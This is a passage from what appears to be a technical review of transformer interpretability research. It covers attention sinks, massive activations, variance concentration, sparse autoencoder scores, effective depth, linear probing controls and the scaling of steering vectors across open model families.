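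An attention sink is a token that receives much of the attention regardless of its content. Because its normalized vector is nearly constant, its key is too, which gives every head a fixed target. In heads that develop a sink, the queries of ordinary tokens lie closer to this key than to the keys of other ordinary tokens. The softmax forces a head's weights to sum to 1, so the head must attend somewhere even when no token is relevant. *Attention Sinks and Compression Valleys in LLMs* (Queipo-de-Llano, Arroyo and colleagues, 2025) reports that the value vector at the sink is close to zero. A head that attends there therefore adds almost nothing to the stream.

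Sinks can also form without massive activations. Sun and colleagues trained seven-billion-parameter Llama-style models from scratch, changing one feature at a time. In the standard design, the largest activation was 3,818 and the sink ratio, roughly the share of heads with a sink, was 46%. Adding a second normalization after each part cut the largest activation to 520 but left the sink ratio at 45%. Replacing normalization with a function that squashes each coordinate separately cut the largest activation to 153 and raised the sink ratio to 61%. All three models predicted text about equally well. A strong sink in an attention map is therefore poor evidence of massive activations in the stream.

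### Peak activations in 27 checkpoints

*Measuring Maximum Activations in Open Large Language Models* (Chen, Tian and colleagues, 2026) is the largest survey so far. It covers 27 checkpoints from eight families: Qwen2.5, its vision-language version Qwen2.5-VL, Qwen3, Qwen3.5, Gemma 2, Gemma 3, Ling and gpt-oss. The survey ran every model on the same 5,000 texts, using each model's own tokenizer. The texts, about 19.5 million tokens in total, included web pages, code, mathematics, reference works and several languages. The survey recorded the largest absolute value at the embeddings, in the residual stream after each layer, in the attention and feed-forward outputs, inside the feed-forward gate, and after the final normalization.

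A maximum could in principle depend on one strange text. To test this, Chen and colleagues repeated the scan on random subsets of 1,000 and 2,000 texts for four models. The peaks kept the same order of magnitude, and their standard deviation across repeats was at most about 10% of the average. Differences between families were far larger:

| Checkpoint | Feed-forward part | Largest activation |
|---|---|---|
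| Qwen3.5-35B-A3B | Mixture of experts | 132 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | Dense | 956 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | Mixture of experts | 1,512 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Dense | 13,248 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | Dense | 30,848 |
| Qwen3-32B | Dense | 35,328 |
| gpt-oss-20b | Mixture of experts | At least 43,008 |
| Gemma-3-27B-it | Dense | 696,320 |

The survey's main analysis used 24 of the checkpoints, and in 22 the maximum activation was in the residual stream. The exceptions were gpt-oss-20b, where it was in a feed-forward output, and Qwen3.5-0.8B, where it came after the final normalization. Twenty of the 24 met the definition of massive activations given above. Qwen2.5-1.5B did not meet it because its peak of 7,968 was only about 570 times the median coordinate of the same token, which was 13.9. Three of the four Qwen3.5 models did not meet it because their activations were small throughout.

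Chen and colleagues describe two patterns in how the peak changes with depth. In Qwen2.5 and gpt-oss, it jumps in an early or middle layer and stays high, as Sun and colleagues reported. In Qwen3.5 and Gemma, it grows more gradually and often reaches its maximum late in the network. Chen and colleagues sorted the models by eye, so the boundary between the patterns is loose. Even so, the gradual pattern shows that Sun and colleagues' account doesn't cover every model family.

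Within a family, larger models usually have higher peaks, although Gemma 2 9B has a lower peak than Gemma 2 2B. Across generations, at similar sizes, peaks rose from Qwen2.5 to Qwen3 and then fell sharply in Qwen3.5, while they rose from Gemma 2 to Gemma 3. However, the survey used base models for Gemma 2 and instruction-tuned models for Gemma 3.

Further training has a much smaller effect. Ling-mini's peak rose from 7,648 to 10,240 over four checkpoints, from 5 trillion to 20 trillion training tokens. Instruction tuning left Qwen2.5-1.5B's peak unchanged, raised the 7B model's by half a percent, and lowered the 32B model's from 30,848 to 22,144. Most of the changes were in late layers, while the high plateau in the middle layers barely changed.

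The survey also reports much lower peaks in mixture-of-experts models. Qwen3-30B-A3B peaks 23.4 times lower than the dense Qwen3-32B, and Qwen3.5-35B-A3B peaks 14.0 times lower than the dense Qwen3.5-27B. This is weak evidence that the experts themselves lower the peak, because there are only two pairs, both from one developer, and the models in each pair may also differ in their training. The second gap also depends on the layer. At the layer used to illustrate Qwen3.5-27B in the survey, the dense model peaks at 167, compared with 132 for the mixture-of-experts model. gpt-oss-20b, also a mixture of experts, has a higher peak than any dense Qwen model in the survey.

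Large peaks can cause large rounding errors when activations are stored at low precision to save memory. The simplest 8-bit scheme divides the range up to the largest value into 127 steps on each side of zero. With a peak of 696,320, each step is about 5,480 wide. The token with this peak has a median coordinate of 31, which rounds to zero along with most of the vector. Better schemes avoid this, but a probe trained on crudely compressed activations may have little besides the outliers to learn from.

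### One direction with most of the variance

The first principal component of a set of activations is the single direction along which they vary most. A few very long vectors that point the same way can almost entirely determine it. If 98 of 100 tokens have vectors of length 10 in scattered directions, and the other two have vectors of length 1,000 in one shared direction, the shared direction holds about 99.5% of the variance, although it only separates those two tokens from the rest.

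Delisle and Tan measured this in the middle layers of ten models from the GPT-2, Pythia, Llama, Qwen and Gemma families, using text from Wikipedia. The first principal component held between 70% and 99.9% of the variance. They then left out the first position, and in a further step any special tokens such as the beginning-of-text marker, and computed the component again:

| Model | All tokens | Without the first position | Also without special tokens |
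|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 96.7% | 3.9% | 3.9% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 96.6% | 2.9% | 2.9% |
| Pythia-1.4B | 95.7% | 91.6% | 91.6% |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 99.9% | 99.7% | 99.7% |
| Gemma-2-2B | 76.5% | 66.7% | 14.9% |

Dropping the first token, a common precaution, therefore solves the problem in GPT-2 and Llama but does almost nothing in Qwen-2.5-7B, where other positions also carry massive activations. Even in Llama, the precaution depends on the tokenizer adding its default beginning-of-text marker before the prompt. When Delisle and Tan switched the marker off, the component still held 91% of Llama's variance after they dropped the first position. In Gemma-2-2B, switching the marker off cut the share to about 9%, even with no tokens excluded. Two studies that both exclude the first token can therefore have very different data if only one uses the tokenizer's default.

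Training produces the dominant direction. In Pythia-160M, its share is 5% at the embeddings, 93% after layer 3 (counting from 0), 45% after layer 10 and 6% after the final normalization. In three copies of the same network with random weights, the share does not exceed about 5% at any layer.

For many labels, the first principal component of the activations carries little useful information. Llama-3.1-8B's activations were averaged over up to 64 tokens of each text, and probes on the full averaged activations reached 86.4% accuracy on four text-classification tasks. Removing the first principal component did not change this accuracy, and probes on that component alone reached 38%.

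The models still depend on this component. In Qwen-2.5-7B, replacing each token's value along the component with the overall average raised the loss from 2.58 to 8.44. In Llama-3.1-8B, this raised the loss from 2.60 to 4.61, but using the average for each token's position in the text instead did not raise the loss. Llama therefore needs a large value along this direction at the right position, but that value hardly depends on what the text says.

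### How 99.96% of the variance can miss a third of the content

Researchers usually judge a sparse autoencoder by the share of variance that its reconstructions explain. When one direction holds nearly all the variance, this score says little about the others. Let w be the share of variance along the first principal component. The unexplained fraction of the total then splits into two parts:

total unexplained = w × (unexplained along the component) + (1 − w) × (unexplained elsewhere)

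In Qwen-2.5-7B, the component accounts for 99.888% of the variance (w), and the autoencoder reconstructs that part almost perfectly. It misses 33% of the remaining 0.112%, but this is only 0.037% of the total variance, so the reported score is 99.96%. The score understates the error outside the component by a factor of about 1/(1 − w), or roughly 890. In Gemma-2-9B, where w is 69%, the factor is only 3.3.

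The dominant direction also affects which learned directions, or features, look important. An autoencoder can reconstruct it with one feature that points exactly along it, or with two that tilt away from it on opposite sides and whose sideways parts cancel when both are active. The standard training objective limits how many features are active at once but does not favor either solution, so the result varies between training runs. Removing one feature of such a pair leaves the other's sideways part uncancelled, which damages the model's predictions and makes the removed feature look important.

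Delisle and Tan trained several autoencoders on each model, changing only the random seed, and ranked the features by how much removing them raised the loss. In Qwen-2.5-7B, only 6% of the 50 most important features had a close match in another run, compared with 48% of all features. A researcher who studied only the top features would mostly be studying features specific to one training run. The two Gemma 2 models, which had the smallest values of w, didn't have this problem.

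To fix this, they subtract the first principal component, train the autoencoder on what remains, and then add the component back. In the affected models, the share of top features that recurred rose to between 73% and 99.5%. The error outside the component fell by 34% in Qwen-2.5-7B but by less than 5% in every other model tested. A substantial part of the content therefore remains unexplained after the correction.

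### Mixing, compression and refinement

Queipo-de-Llano and colleagues propose that massive activations divide a model's depth into three phases. In roughly the first 20% of the layers, attention is diffuse and mixes information between many tokens. Between about 20% and 85%, massive activations are present, attention goes largely to sinks, and there is little mixing. In the last 15%, the other tokens' vectors have grown closer in length to the first token's vector, and many heads attend to a specific nearby position, such as the previous token. The boundaries are approximate, and in some models the mixing phase lasts only one layer.

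The middle phase is called compression because most of the total squared length of a prompt's token vectors lies along one direction. Suppose the vectors are stacked into a matrix, M is the squared length of the first token's vector, and R is the sum of the squared lengths of the rest. The strongest direction in the matrix then accounts for at least M / (M + R) of the total squared length. If a prompt has 1,000 tokens, and the first vector has length 1,000 while each of the others has length 1, then M is 1,000,000 and R is 999, so at least 99.9% of the total lies along one direction. Queipo-de-Llano and colleagues measured this concentration as an entropy, which is low when few directions dominate. In six models that read grade-school mathematics problems, the entropy dropped in the same layers where the first token's norm rose sharply and sinks appeared.

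They also tested the cause in Llama 3 8B by deleting the first layer's feed-forward output at the first token only. Without it, the first token's norm stayed within a factor of two of the others. The entropy stayed between 0.4 and 0.5 instead of falling to 0.02 as it normally does, and no attention heads formed sinks. In some other models, including Qwen2 7B, massive activations build up in several stages, and deleting one stage removed only part of the effect.

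It is less clear that the middle layers compress the text itself. The entropy is computed over the whole matrix, so one long vector can lower it even if the others stay as varied as before. Measurements by Delisle and Tan suggest that this is largely what happens in Llama-3.1-8B, where no direction holds more than about 3% of the variance once the first token is removed. In Qwen-2.5-7B, long vectors at other positions would have the same effect.

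Other findings also support the idea of phases. Probes that classify whole texts do best between 25% and 75% of the depth, while next-token predictions read with the logit lens keep improving to the last layer. But these findings don't show that massive activations cause the phases. Sun and colleagues trained models with little or no sign of massive activations, and these predicted text just as well. Chen and colleagues found no high plateau through the middle layers of Qwen3.5. The three phases fit Llama 3 and Pythia best and need separate checks in newer families.

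### Effective depth

How much the stream changes from layer to layer is a separate question. Gahtan, Galil and Bronstein (2026), in *The Residual Stream's Effective Depth*, answer it with one number per model. They ran 10,000 passages from educational web pages through sixteen models and averaged the stream over each passage. They then compared every pair of layers with a similarity score from 0 to 1, called centred kernel alignment, which ignores rotation and overall scale. With r(k) as the average similarity between layers that are k apart, the effective depth of a model with L layers is

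D = L / (1 + 2 × sum over k of (1 − k/L) × r(k))

D equals L when the layers' activations are all unrelated, and 1 when they are all the same up to rotation and scale. With two layers, the formula reduces to D = 2 / (1 + r(1)). Suppose the two layers add equally large but unrelated updates. The stream contains the first update after the first layer and both updates after the second, so the similarity r(1) is 1/2. D is then only 1.33, even though the two updates are unrelated.

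The general value for unrelated updates of equal size is 2L/(L + 1), which stays below 2 however deep the model is. For 32 layers it is 1.94. An effective depth of 1.5 therefore doesn't mean that a model uses only one or two of its layers. Each layer's output is a running total, and running totals resemble one another. The informative quantity is the distance from the reference value:

| Model | Effective depth | Distance from the reference | Distance with every token scaled to equal length | First token's norm relative to others, at its highest |
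|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-1.4B | 1.42 | 26% below | 42% below | 25× |
| OLMo-2-7B | 1.15 | 41% below | 41% below | 1.5× |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.47 | 24% below | 41% below | 310× |
| Mistral-7B | 1.54 | 21% below | 42% below | 203× |
| Gemma-3-12B | 2.30 | 18% above | 34% below | 11× |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 1.15 | 41% below | 44% below | 3.4× |

Fifteen of the sixteen models are below the reference, which means that their layers are more alike than unrelated updates would make them. Gahtan and colleagues traced most of this to similarity between the updates. When they adjusted the reference for the measured sizes of the updates, all sixteen models were below it. When they also included the measured similarity between updates, all sixteen were above it.

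Gemma-3-12B is the exception, but it falls below the reference under each of three separate controls. It is 42% below when only the second token of each passage is used, 34% below when every token is scaled to the same length, and 31% below when the first principal component is removed. Gemma-3-27B starts 8% above the reference and also falls below it under each control. The anomaly therefore comes from a few long vectors that dominate the average. The same controls also shrink the differences between families. With every token scaled to the same length, the six models in the table are all between 34% and 44% below the reference, so much of the apparent contrast between Llama and OLMo 2 came from Llama's first token.

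Gahtan and colleagues then tested whether Gemma's extra normalization steps caused the anomaly. Switching off the normalization of queries and keys in the trained 12B model increased the distance from 17% to 47% above the reference, while switching off the normalization after each part moved the model to 48% below. Neither result identifies a cause, because a trained model depends on its normalization steps and may stop working properly without them. A Gemma-3-4B network with random weights was 44% below the reference, and small Gemma-style models were about 41% below after a short period of training. The architecture alone evidently does not produce the anomaly, which may also need long training, greater size or a later stage of Google's process.

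Effective depth is similar with trained and random weights in the nine models where both were measured, which suggests that much of the low effective depth comes from the architecture. Llama-3.1-8B has an effective depth of about 1.5 when trained and 1.1 with random weights, and the two values are almost equal for OLMo-2-7B. Changes during training differ by model family. OLMo 2 models were about 40% below the reference at their earliest trained checkpoints and stayed there through as many as 5 trillion tokens, while Pythia-1.4B moved from 44% below at 2 billion tokens to 26% below at 300 billion.

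Neighbouring layers have an average similarity of 0.96 in Llama-3.1-8B and 0.99 in OLMo-2-7B, so a probe that works at layers 15, 16 and 17 provides little more evidence than one that works at only one of them.

### Residual norms across families and tokens

The first token's norm, in the last column of the table, ranges from 1.5 times that of other tokens in OLMo-2-7B to 310 times in Llama-3.1-8B. This affects any average over tokens. In a text of 100 tokens where the first has norm 310 and the rest have norm 1, the mean norm is 4.1 and the median is 1. A researcher who scaled a steering vector to the mean would make it about four times too strong for almost every token, though the same choice would make little difference in OLMo-2-7B.

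Long vectors can also occur beyond the first position. Delisle and Tan sorted tokens into ordinary ones and ones with unusually large norms. From their variance figures one can estimate how far apart the two groups are, assuming that the large-norm tokens account for all the variance along the first principal component:

| Model, middle layer | Share of large-norm tokens | Their distance from the others along the component | Typical distance from the mean in all other directions |
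|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 1.4% | about 3,000 | about 64 |
| Pythia-1.4B | 2.9% | about 1,200 | about 41 |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 1.9% | about 15,000 | about 68 |

Activations in the three models vary by similar amounts in the directions that carry most of the content, but their outliers differ by more than a factor of ten. The median norm over ordinary tokens is therefore a better basis for comparing them than the mean or the maximum.

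In Gemma 3 the ordinary values are large too. At the layers that Chen and colleagues chose to represent each model, the threshold for the top 1% of activations is about 600 in Gemma-3-27B-it and about 4 in Qwen3-8B. The same steering vector would therefore be much weaker relative to the activations in Gemma. The large ordinary values also explain why the first token's activation vector in Gemma-3-12B is only 11 times as long as the others, even though Gemma 3 has the highest peaks in the survey. Judging whether one token stands out requires the whole distribution of norms, since a high peak shows only that some coordinate is large.

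### What these comparisons leave open

Released model families differ in data, training and architecture at once, so a difference between two of them can't be attributed to any one feature. The low peaks of Qwen3.5, for example, could come from its hybrid architecture, its gated attention or its changed training data. The gates are a plausible cause, because Sun and colleagues found that gates computed from the current activations nearly eliminated massive activations in their own 7B models. But nobody outside Alibaba can retrain Qwen3.5 without its gates, and the survey includes no version of the model that differs only in its gates.

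Gemma-3-27B-it has the largest peak activations in the survey, although its architecture suggests they would be small. Gemma 3 normalizes both before and after each part, the same arrangement that reduced the largest activation from 3,818 to 520 in experiments by Sun and colleagues. Its learned scales might be large enough to undo the limit that normalization imposes, or Google's training might differ in some way that matters more. The published measurements don't distinguish these explanations.

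Chen and colleagues used texts of at most 4,096 tokens, far shorter than the contexts many of these models accept, and Delisle and Tan trained their autoencoders on passages of at most 128 tokens. None of the models in these two studies or in the work on effective depth comes from DeepSeek or Moonshot AI. It is therefore unknown whether one direction dominates the variance in the parallel streams of DeepSeek-V4 or the restarting stream of Kimi K3, or how the norms in those streams are spread across tokens.

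## Probing studies: what can be read from activations

Residual norms and principal components describe activations without reference to what the text means. Probing studies add labels so that researchers can test which properties of the text a linear probe recovers at each layer. High scores are easy to get and to misread, and several recent studies have reinterpreted early results after adding missing controls.

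### How a probing study is built

Poulis, Crovella and Terzi (2026) followed the usual steps in *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs*. Their simplest dataset contains 1,594 statements of the form "The city of Paris is in France", half of them true. They ran each statement through Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and recorded the residual stream at the closing full stop, because the last position can draw on the whole sentence. At each layer they fitted a separate probe on 70% of the statements and tested it on the other 30%. They measured AUROC, the probability that the probe ranks a random true statement above a random false one. Random guessing scores 0.5, a perfect probe scores 1, and a probe that ranks every pair the wrong way round scores 0.

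The held-out test is essential because the probe has 4,096 weights and only 1,116 training statements. With so many weights, a linear probe can almost always fit the training labels perfectly, even if they are random.

If a probe trained on shuffled labels beats chance on held-out data, information has leaked between the training and test sets. *Layer-wise Linear Probing of an Encoder-free Audio-capable Language Model* (2026) includes this check at every layer of gemma-4-12B, using five-fold cross-validation, in which each fifth of the data serves once as the test set. A control task, which Hewitt and Liang introduced in 2019, instead gives each word a random label that stays the same whenever the word recurs, so a probe can succeed only by memorizing the label for each word.

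Neither control tests whether the wording alone gives the label away. That requires a baseline that doesn't use the model's activations. *Structured but Silent* (2026) trained probes on four models, from the Llama, Qwen, Gemma and Mistral families, to predict which capabilities a request calls for. The probes were 92.5% to 94.8% accurate, while classifiers that used only the text reached 83% to 86%. On requests with deceptive wording, the probes fell to between 58% and 62% and the best text classifier fell to 39%, so the probes' lead over that classifier grew from 7–9 percentage points to 20–24.

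Studies often report the layer where the probe does best, which means little if several layers tie. In *Hallucination Is Linearly Decodable from Mid-Layer Hidden States in Quantized LLMs* (2026), probes on a synthetic benchmark scored a perfect 1.000 at several late layers, so the reported peak was arbitrary. Jiang (2026), in *Refit the Probe*, breaks ties by choosing the shallowest layer within half a percentage point of the maximum.

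### Truth directions

Early studies suggested that models might have a single direction for truth. In 2023, Azaria and Mitchell trained classifiers on hidden states to separate true statements from false ones, but Levinstein and Herrmann later found that the classifiers failed on negated statements. Marks and Tegmark reported linear truth directions in Llama models that carried over to new topics and sentence structures. Bürger and colleagues traced the failure on negated statements to a second direction, along which true and false statements swap sides when they contain "not". The last two studies analysed only selected layers.

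Poulis and colleagues tested probes at every layer. A probe trained on plain statements classified such statements almost perfectly from layer 4 onward, but in layers 4 to 10 its AUROC on negated statements was close to 0. A probe that detected only whether the city and country belong together would produce this result, because "The city of Paris is not in Australia" is true but pairs Paris with the wrong country. In the middle layers, probes trained on plain statements also worked on negated ones. Bürger and colleagues had analysed layer 12, where the general direction and the one that flips with negation each explain about 33% of the truth-related variance. At layer 7, the general direction explains about 10% and the one that flips explains about 38%, so the two-direction account describes a transition between layers.

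Truth directions also depend on the task. A probe trained to check counts over two cities scored 0.57 on lists of five, while one trained on lists of five scored 0.82. Putting "Is the following correct?" before a simple fact made the probe direction almost perpendicular to the one found without the question. *The Geometries of Truth Are Orthogonal Across Tasks* (2025) also found that truth probes generally fail on new tasks, with some transfer between similar ones. Comparing truth directions in two model families therefore requires keeping the task and prompt fixed and covering many layers.

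### Maps and timelines

Gurnee and Tegmark fitted linear probes to Llama-2 that predicted the coordinates of places and the dates of historical figures. They described such representations of space and time as ingredients of a world model. *World Properties without World Models* (Barenholtz, 2026) reproduced their results for Llama-2-7B and ran the same probes on static embeddings. These embeddings give each word one fixed vector, computed from the words that occur near it, and no network processes the name. Another set of embeddings has one vector per Wikipedia article, so places or people that share a name have separate vectors.

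| Representation | R² for latitude / longitude | Median error for places | R² for year of death |
|---|---|---|---|
| GloVe word vectors, averaged over the name | 0.48 / 0.55 | 3,480 km | 0.54 |
| Wikipedia article vectors | 0.79 / 0.79 | 2,448 km | 0.80 |
| Pythia-2.8B | 0.77 / 0.81 | 1,192 km | 0.74 |
| Llama-2-7B | 0.89 / 0.90 | 758 km | 0.82 |

R² is 1 for perfect predictions and 0 for predictions no better than always guessing the average. The article vectors match Pythia's R² on places, but their median error is twice as large, so R² alone does not show the difference in precision.

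Much of Llama's advantage over word vectors comes from putting places in the right country. Predicting each place's position as the average for its country would give an R² of about 0.96. Within countries, Llama's predicted latitudes correlate with the true ones at only 0.35. When Barenholtz held out a whole continent at a time, predictions from every representation were worse than guessing the average, which is evidence against a general map. *Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations* (2026) offers an explanation for the success of static embeddings. How often two place names occur together depends mainly on the distance between the places, and training on such statistics is enough to make coordinates linearly readable.

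### One phrase in three decoder models

*Contrastive Projection* (Tuomi, 2026) compares how Pythia-1.4B, Qwen2.5-1.5B and Microsoft's Phi-2 process "The hot dog was" and "The cold dog was". The method subtracts one prompt's residual stream from the other's at the same position and applies the output matrix to the difference. The subtraction cancels whatever the prompts share, and the highest-scoring words indicate how they differ.

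Tuomi also trained a linear probe on unambiguous nouns for foods and animals, and its five-fold accuracy was 1.00 in all three models. The probe gave "dog" a probability of food of at least 0.99 after "hot" and at most 0.01 after "cold". The token is the same in both phrases, so the difference must come from context. The models may represent "hot dog" as a compound, or the probe may only be picking up the effect of "hot", which often occurs near food words. Testing a phrase such as "hot cat" would help separate the two explanations.

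The models differed much more in the layers at which food words became readable. The layer counts below come from the published configurations.

| Model | Layers | Food words readable at "dog" | Food meaning reaches "was" | Relative depth at "was" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-2 | 32 | Layer 4 | Layer 5 | 16% |
| Pythia-1.4B | 24 | Layers 15–17, after averaging five contrasts | Layer 14 | 58% |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 28 | Only partly, even after averaging | Layer 12 | 43% |

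In Phi-2, the feed-forward part of layer 4 writes the food meaning at "dog", and an attention head in layer 5 copies it to "was". Tuomi checked this by replacing activations in the hot-dog prompt with those from the cold-dog prompt. Replacing the residual stream at "dog" at layer 2 cut the probability of a food word from 0.16 to 0.00, while the same replacement at layer 20 left it at 0.13. By layer 20 the information had moved to "was", and replacing the stream there cut the probability to 0.00.

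Tuomi concludes that all three models resolve the phrase at the noun and then pass the result on, but the replacement experiment covered only Phi-2. In Pythia, food words became readable at "was" before they became readable at "dog", so the readout doesn't establish that the model resolves the phrase at the noun first.

The differences in depth don't follow the differences in architecture. Phi-2 shares Pythia's parallel layout and its separate keys and values for each head, yet these two models are the furthest apart in depth. Qwen, with grouped-query attention and a sequential layout, falls between them. One hand-picked phrase and three models are too little evidence to establish the causes.

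The words in such a readout are also specific to one network. Tuomi read four other contrasts in five copies of Pythia-410M that differed only in their random starting weights. The copies' top-ten word lists overlapped by an average of 0.08, where 1 means identical, although the difference favoured the right concept in all 20 cases.

### Syntax in encoders and decoders

Vigneaux, Kennedy and colleagues (2026), in *Representation of syntax in LLMs through the lens of linear distance*, compared three encoders, which read a sentence in both directions, with two decoders. They used structural probes, which look for a whole grammatical tree instead of one label. The probe is a matrix B that maps each word's activation x to 64 numbers, fitted so that

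‖B(xᵢ − xⱼ)‖² ≈ number of links between words i and j in the tree

The predicted tree connects all the mapped points using links with the smallest total length, and the score is the share of true links it recovers.

Vigneaux and colleagues fitted a probe at successive sites along each model's residual stream. They compared the models at the site where each model's probe performed best, rather than at the same relative depth.

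| Model | Type | Best site, counting from 0 | Relative depth | Links recovered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT-base | Encoder | 16 of 25 | 64% | 81.5% |
| DeBERTa-v3-base | Encoder | 9 of 12 | 75% | 78.8% |
| ModernBERT-base | Encoder | 30 of 45 | 67% | 76.2% |
| GPT-2-base | Decoder | 16 of 25 | 64% | 77.6% |
| GPT-J-6B | Decoder | 8 of 28 | 29% | 78.3% |

A comparison at two-thirds depth would have suited four of the models and measured GPT-J well past its peak.

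In all five models, the probes recovered a grammatical relation less often when its two words were typically further apart and when its head words varied more in meaning. Together with the spread of the distances, these factors explained between 61% and 75% of the variation in errors across 42 relations.

As a control, Vigneaux and colleagues probed a version of the encoder RoBERTa trained on sentences with shuffled word order. Its best score was 9.3%, and the effect of distance disappeared, so neither the probe nor the test sentences produce the pattern by themselves. The agreement among the other five models may still reflect English grammar more than any shared internal mechanism. Vigneaux and colleagues note that they haven't shown the models use the syntax their probes detect.

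### Does the architecture force features to be linear?

Most layers of a transformer contain nonlinear steps, so the success of linear probes needs an explanation. Saurez, Lee and Har (2026), in *Why Linear Interpretability Works*, argue that the architecture makes some features linearly readable. Their theorem covers features that recur across contexts and that the model can pass through a linear interface, meaning either the output matrix W_U or the part of attention that copies values. For the output matrix, this requires a fixed weighting φ of the logits that gives the feature's value in every context:

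φ · (W_U h) = g(f)

Here h is the activation, f is the feature's value, and g turns that value into a number. If w = W_Uᵀφ, the left side becomes w · h, the score of a linear probe. Two contexts with the same value of f must have the same score, so their activations can differ only in directions perpendicular to w.

The theorem's argument explains why anything that directly sets the token scores has to be in linear form by the end of the network. But the theorem's definition of a feature already includes a linear readout, so it doesn't show that truth or toxicity must be such a feature.

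Saurez and colleagues replaced the output matrix of a two-layer transformer with a small nonlinear network and trained the model on division modulo 97. The model reached about 95% accuracy, while a linear probe on the same activations reached about 20%. In some runs with other random seeds, the model arranged the numbers in a circle and the probe succeeded too. A nonlinear output network therefore allows representations that a linear probe can't read, but doesn't require them. Feed-forward layers also process activations nonlinearly, so the middle layers of ordinary models may hold some information that linear probes can't read.

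The theorem rests on four assumptions about the architecture, and newer models depart from each of them:

| Assumption | Departure | Consequence for a linear probe |
|---|---|---|
| Layers only add to one residual stream | DeepSeek-V4 mixes four streams; Kimi K3 restarts its sum at each block | A feature's size depends on the mixing weights |
| Attention copies content through a fixed linear map | Recent Qwen models and Kimi K3 gate the attention output, and use recurrent layers | What gets through depends on the current token |
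| All tokens share the same parameters | Mixture-of-experts models send tokens to different experts | Experts may write one feature along different directions |
| Token scores are linear in the final stream | Llama, Qwen and most other families normalize it first | The size of w · h changes with the token |

The first departure may do little harm to probes. DeepSeek-V4 and Kimi K3 combine whole vectors with one weight per vector, so a feature that lies along the same direction in every source keeps that direction in the mixture. The proof also uses only the readout, so it still applies to whatever vector reaches the output matrix.

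Normalization seems to have little effect in practice. Vigneaux and colleagues found that structural probes on GPT-2 peaked at 77.6% without it and 77.4% with it. The effects of gates and experts are harder to rule out, because both can change which directions carry a feature at each token. Saurez and colleagues tested two Llama 3 models, Mistral-7B and GPT-2 small, none of which has gates or experts. Their study also left out features that act through queries and keys.

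### Removing a direction and fitting the probe again

The simple removal test described earlier subtracts a probe's direction and measures the change in behaviour. Jiang tested whether the subtraction actually removes the property. The main experiments used small four-layer models, including transformers and Mamba (a recurrent design without attention), trained on artificial tasks such as tracking how deeply brackets are nested or whether a string contains an odd number of ones.

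After removing the probe's direction, Jiang fitted a new probe at the same layer. For a transformer on the bracket task, accuracy was 1.000 before and after. For Mamba on the odd-or-even task, accuracy went from 0.987 to 0.988. In 58 of 60 runs, the new probe's accuracy was within 0.02 of the original's.

Removing the direction a probe reads does not show whether the model needs the property, because the activation may store it more than once. Suppose the activation stores a property y twice, as (y, y), and the probe reads the first coordinate. Removing that direction leaves (0, y), and a new probe can read y from the second coordinate. If the next layer also reads the first coordinate, the model fails although y is still present. If the next layer reads the second, the model performs as before although it uses y. On the bracket task, removing one direction reduced the transformer's accuracy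 by almost a third, while the new probe lost no accuracy.

In a stronger test, the researcher repeatedly fits a probe and removes its direction until no linear probe beats chance or the number of directions reaches a fixed limit. The researcher then removes all these directions from the running model and compares the damage with that from removing an equal number of random directions. Elazar and colleagues used this kind of repeated removal on BERT. In Jiang's small models, removing a single direction caused a loss of at most 4.9% on the odd-or-even task and a similar permutation task. Removing the whole set eliminated between 78% and 98% of the above-chance accuracy in nine of ten task-model combinations, while removing random sets caused a loss of at most 4%.

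The stronger test also has limits. It often removed most of a layer's 128 dimensions, and information can survive in a nonlinear form. In one Mamba run, no linear probe could recover the answer after 23 removals, but the model still solved the task. Jiang also fine-tuned Pythia-160M and Mamba-130M on the odd-or-even task, where removal caused average losses of 71% and 89%, respectively. Results varied widely between runs, and only four of 16 runs across both models and two tasks reached chance within the limit of 256 directions.

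A large drop after removing one direction therefore shows that the model is sensitive to that direction. To claim that the model depends on the property, researchers have to fit a new probe after the removal and confirm that it fails. This check is unnecessary for claims about the direction itself. For example, Delisle and Tan's finding that Llama-3.1-8B depends on its first principal component doesn't rely on any label.

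The layer where a probe performs best can also differ from the layer where removing the probe's direction does the most damage. On the bracket task, Pythia-160M's probe was best at layer 11, but removing its direction did the most damage at layer 7. In Pythia-410M, the two layers were 22 and 9.

### What probes reveal about a model's organisation

With suitable controls, a probe can show that a property is linearly readable at a given site, and a layer sweep can show where it becomes readable. Layer sweeps are also useful for comparing model families. *Cultural Awareness is Represented but Not Decoded* (2026) probed 18 open-weight models, both dense and mixture-of-experts, for the culture that a mythological motif belongs to. The layer where the probe worked best varied by family, but in every model the logit lens began to show the answer only in the last 12% of layers.

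That late onset doesn't hold for every model. *Do Transformers Use their Depth Adaptively?* (2026) applied the logit lens to questions about family relations in GPT-2, Pythia, Phi, Qwen and Llama models, and found that answers became readable about two-thirds of the way through the layers. The point varied between model families but was consistent within each.

A profile also can't show which computations produce a property or how the model uses it. *How Do Linear Probes Emerge?* (Palit, Draye and colleagues, 2026) traced a probe's score and the model's next-token prediction back to sparse features in the feed-forward parts. In Gemma-2-2B, removing the features that contributed only to a toxicity probe cut its average score from 102.5 to 41.3 without changing the top next token in any prompt. Removing the features that contributed only to the prediction changed the top token in every prompt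 and left the probe's score at 101.8.

The separation was less clear for truthfulness, where removing the probe's features changed the next token in 25% of prompts. In Llama-3.2-1B, the same removal hardly affected the truthfulness score. The next token is also a narrow measure of whether a model uses information, because information about a toxic quotation in the prompt may affect the output only several sentences later.

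## Steering studies: choosing where and how strongly to intervene

A probe can find a direction that the model does not use, so researchers often add a vector in that direction to the activations and measure how the output changes. The right layer, site within the layer, token positions, and strength for this intervention depend on the model. For example, a vector long enough to change Llama's writing style can have no visible effect in Gemma, while one long enough to change Gemma's style can make Llama's output incoherent.

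Much current practice goes back to contrastive activation addition, which Rimsky and colleagues introduced on Meta's Llama 2 in 2023. They computed mean-difference vectors from pairs of prompts that differed in one behaviour. In *When Is a Steerable Concept Representation Real?*, Wu, Zhao and Chen (2026) point out that researchers still usually report steering strength in raw activation units, as Rimsky and colleagues did. These units aren't comparable between models.

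### Relative strength

If v̂ is a steering vector scaled to length 1 and ‖h‖ is the residual norm, the relative strength of adding αv̂ is

c = α / ‖h‖, or α = c‖h‖

The intervention then becomes h′ = h + c‖h‖v̂, the form that Wu and colleagues used in an audit of 17 models.

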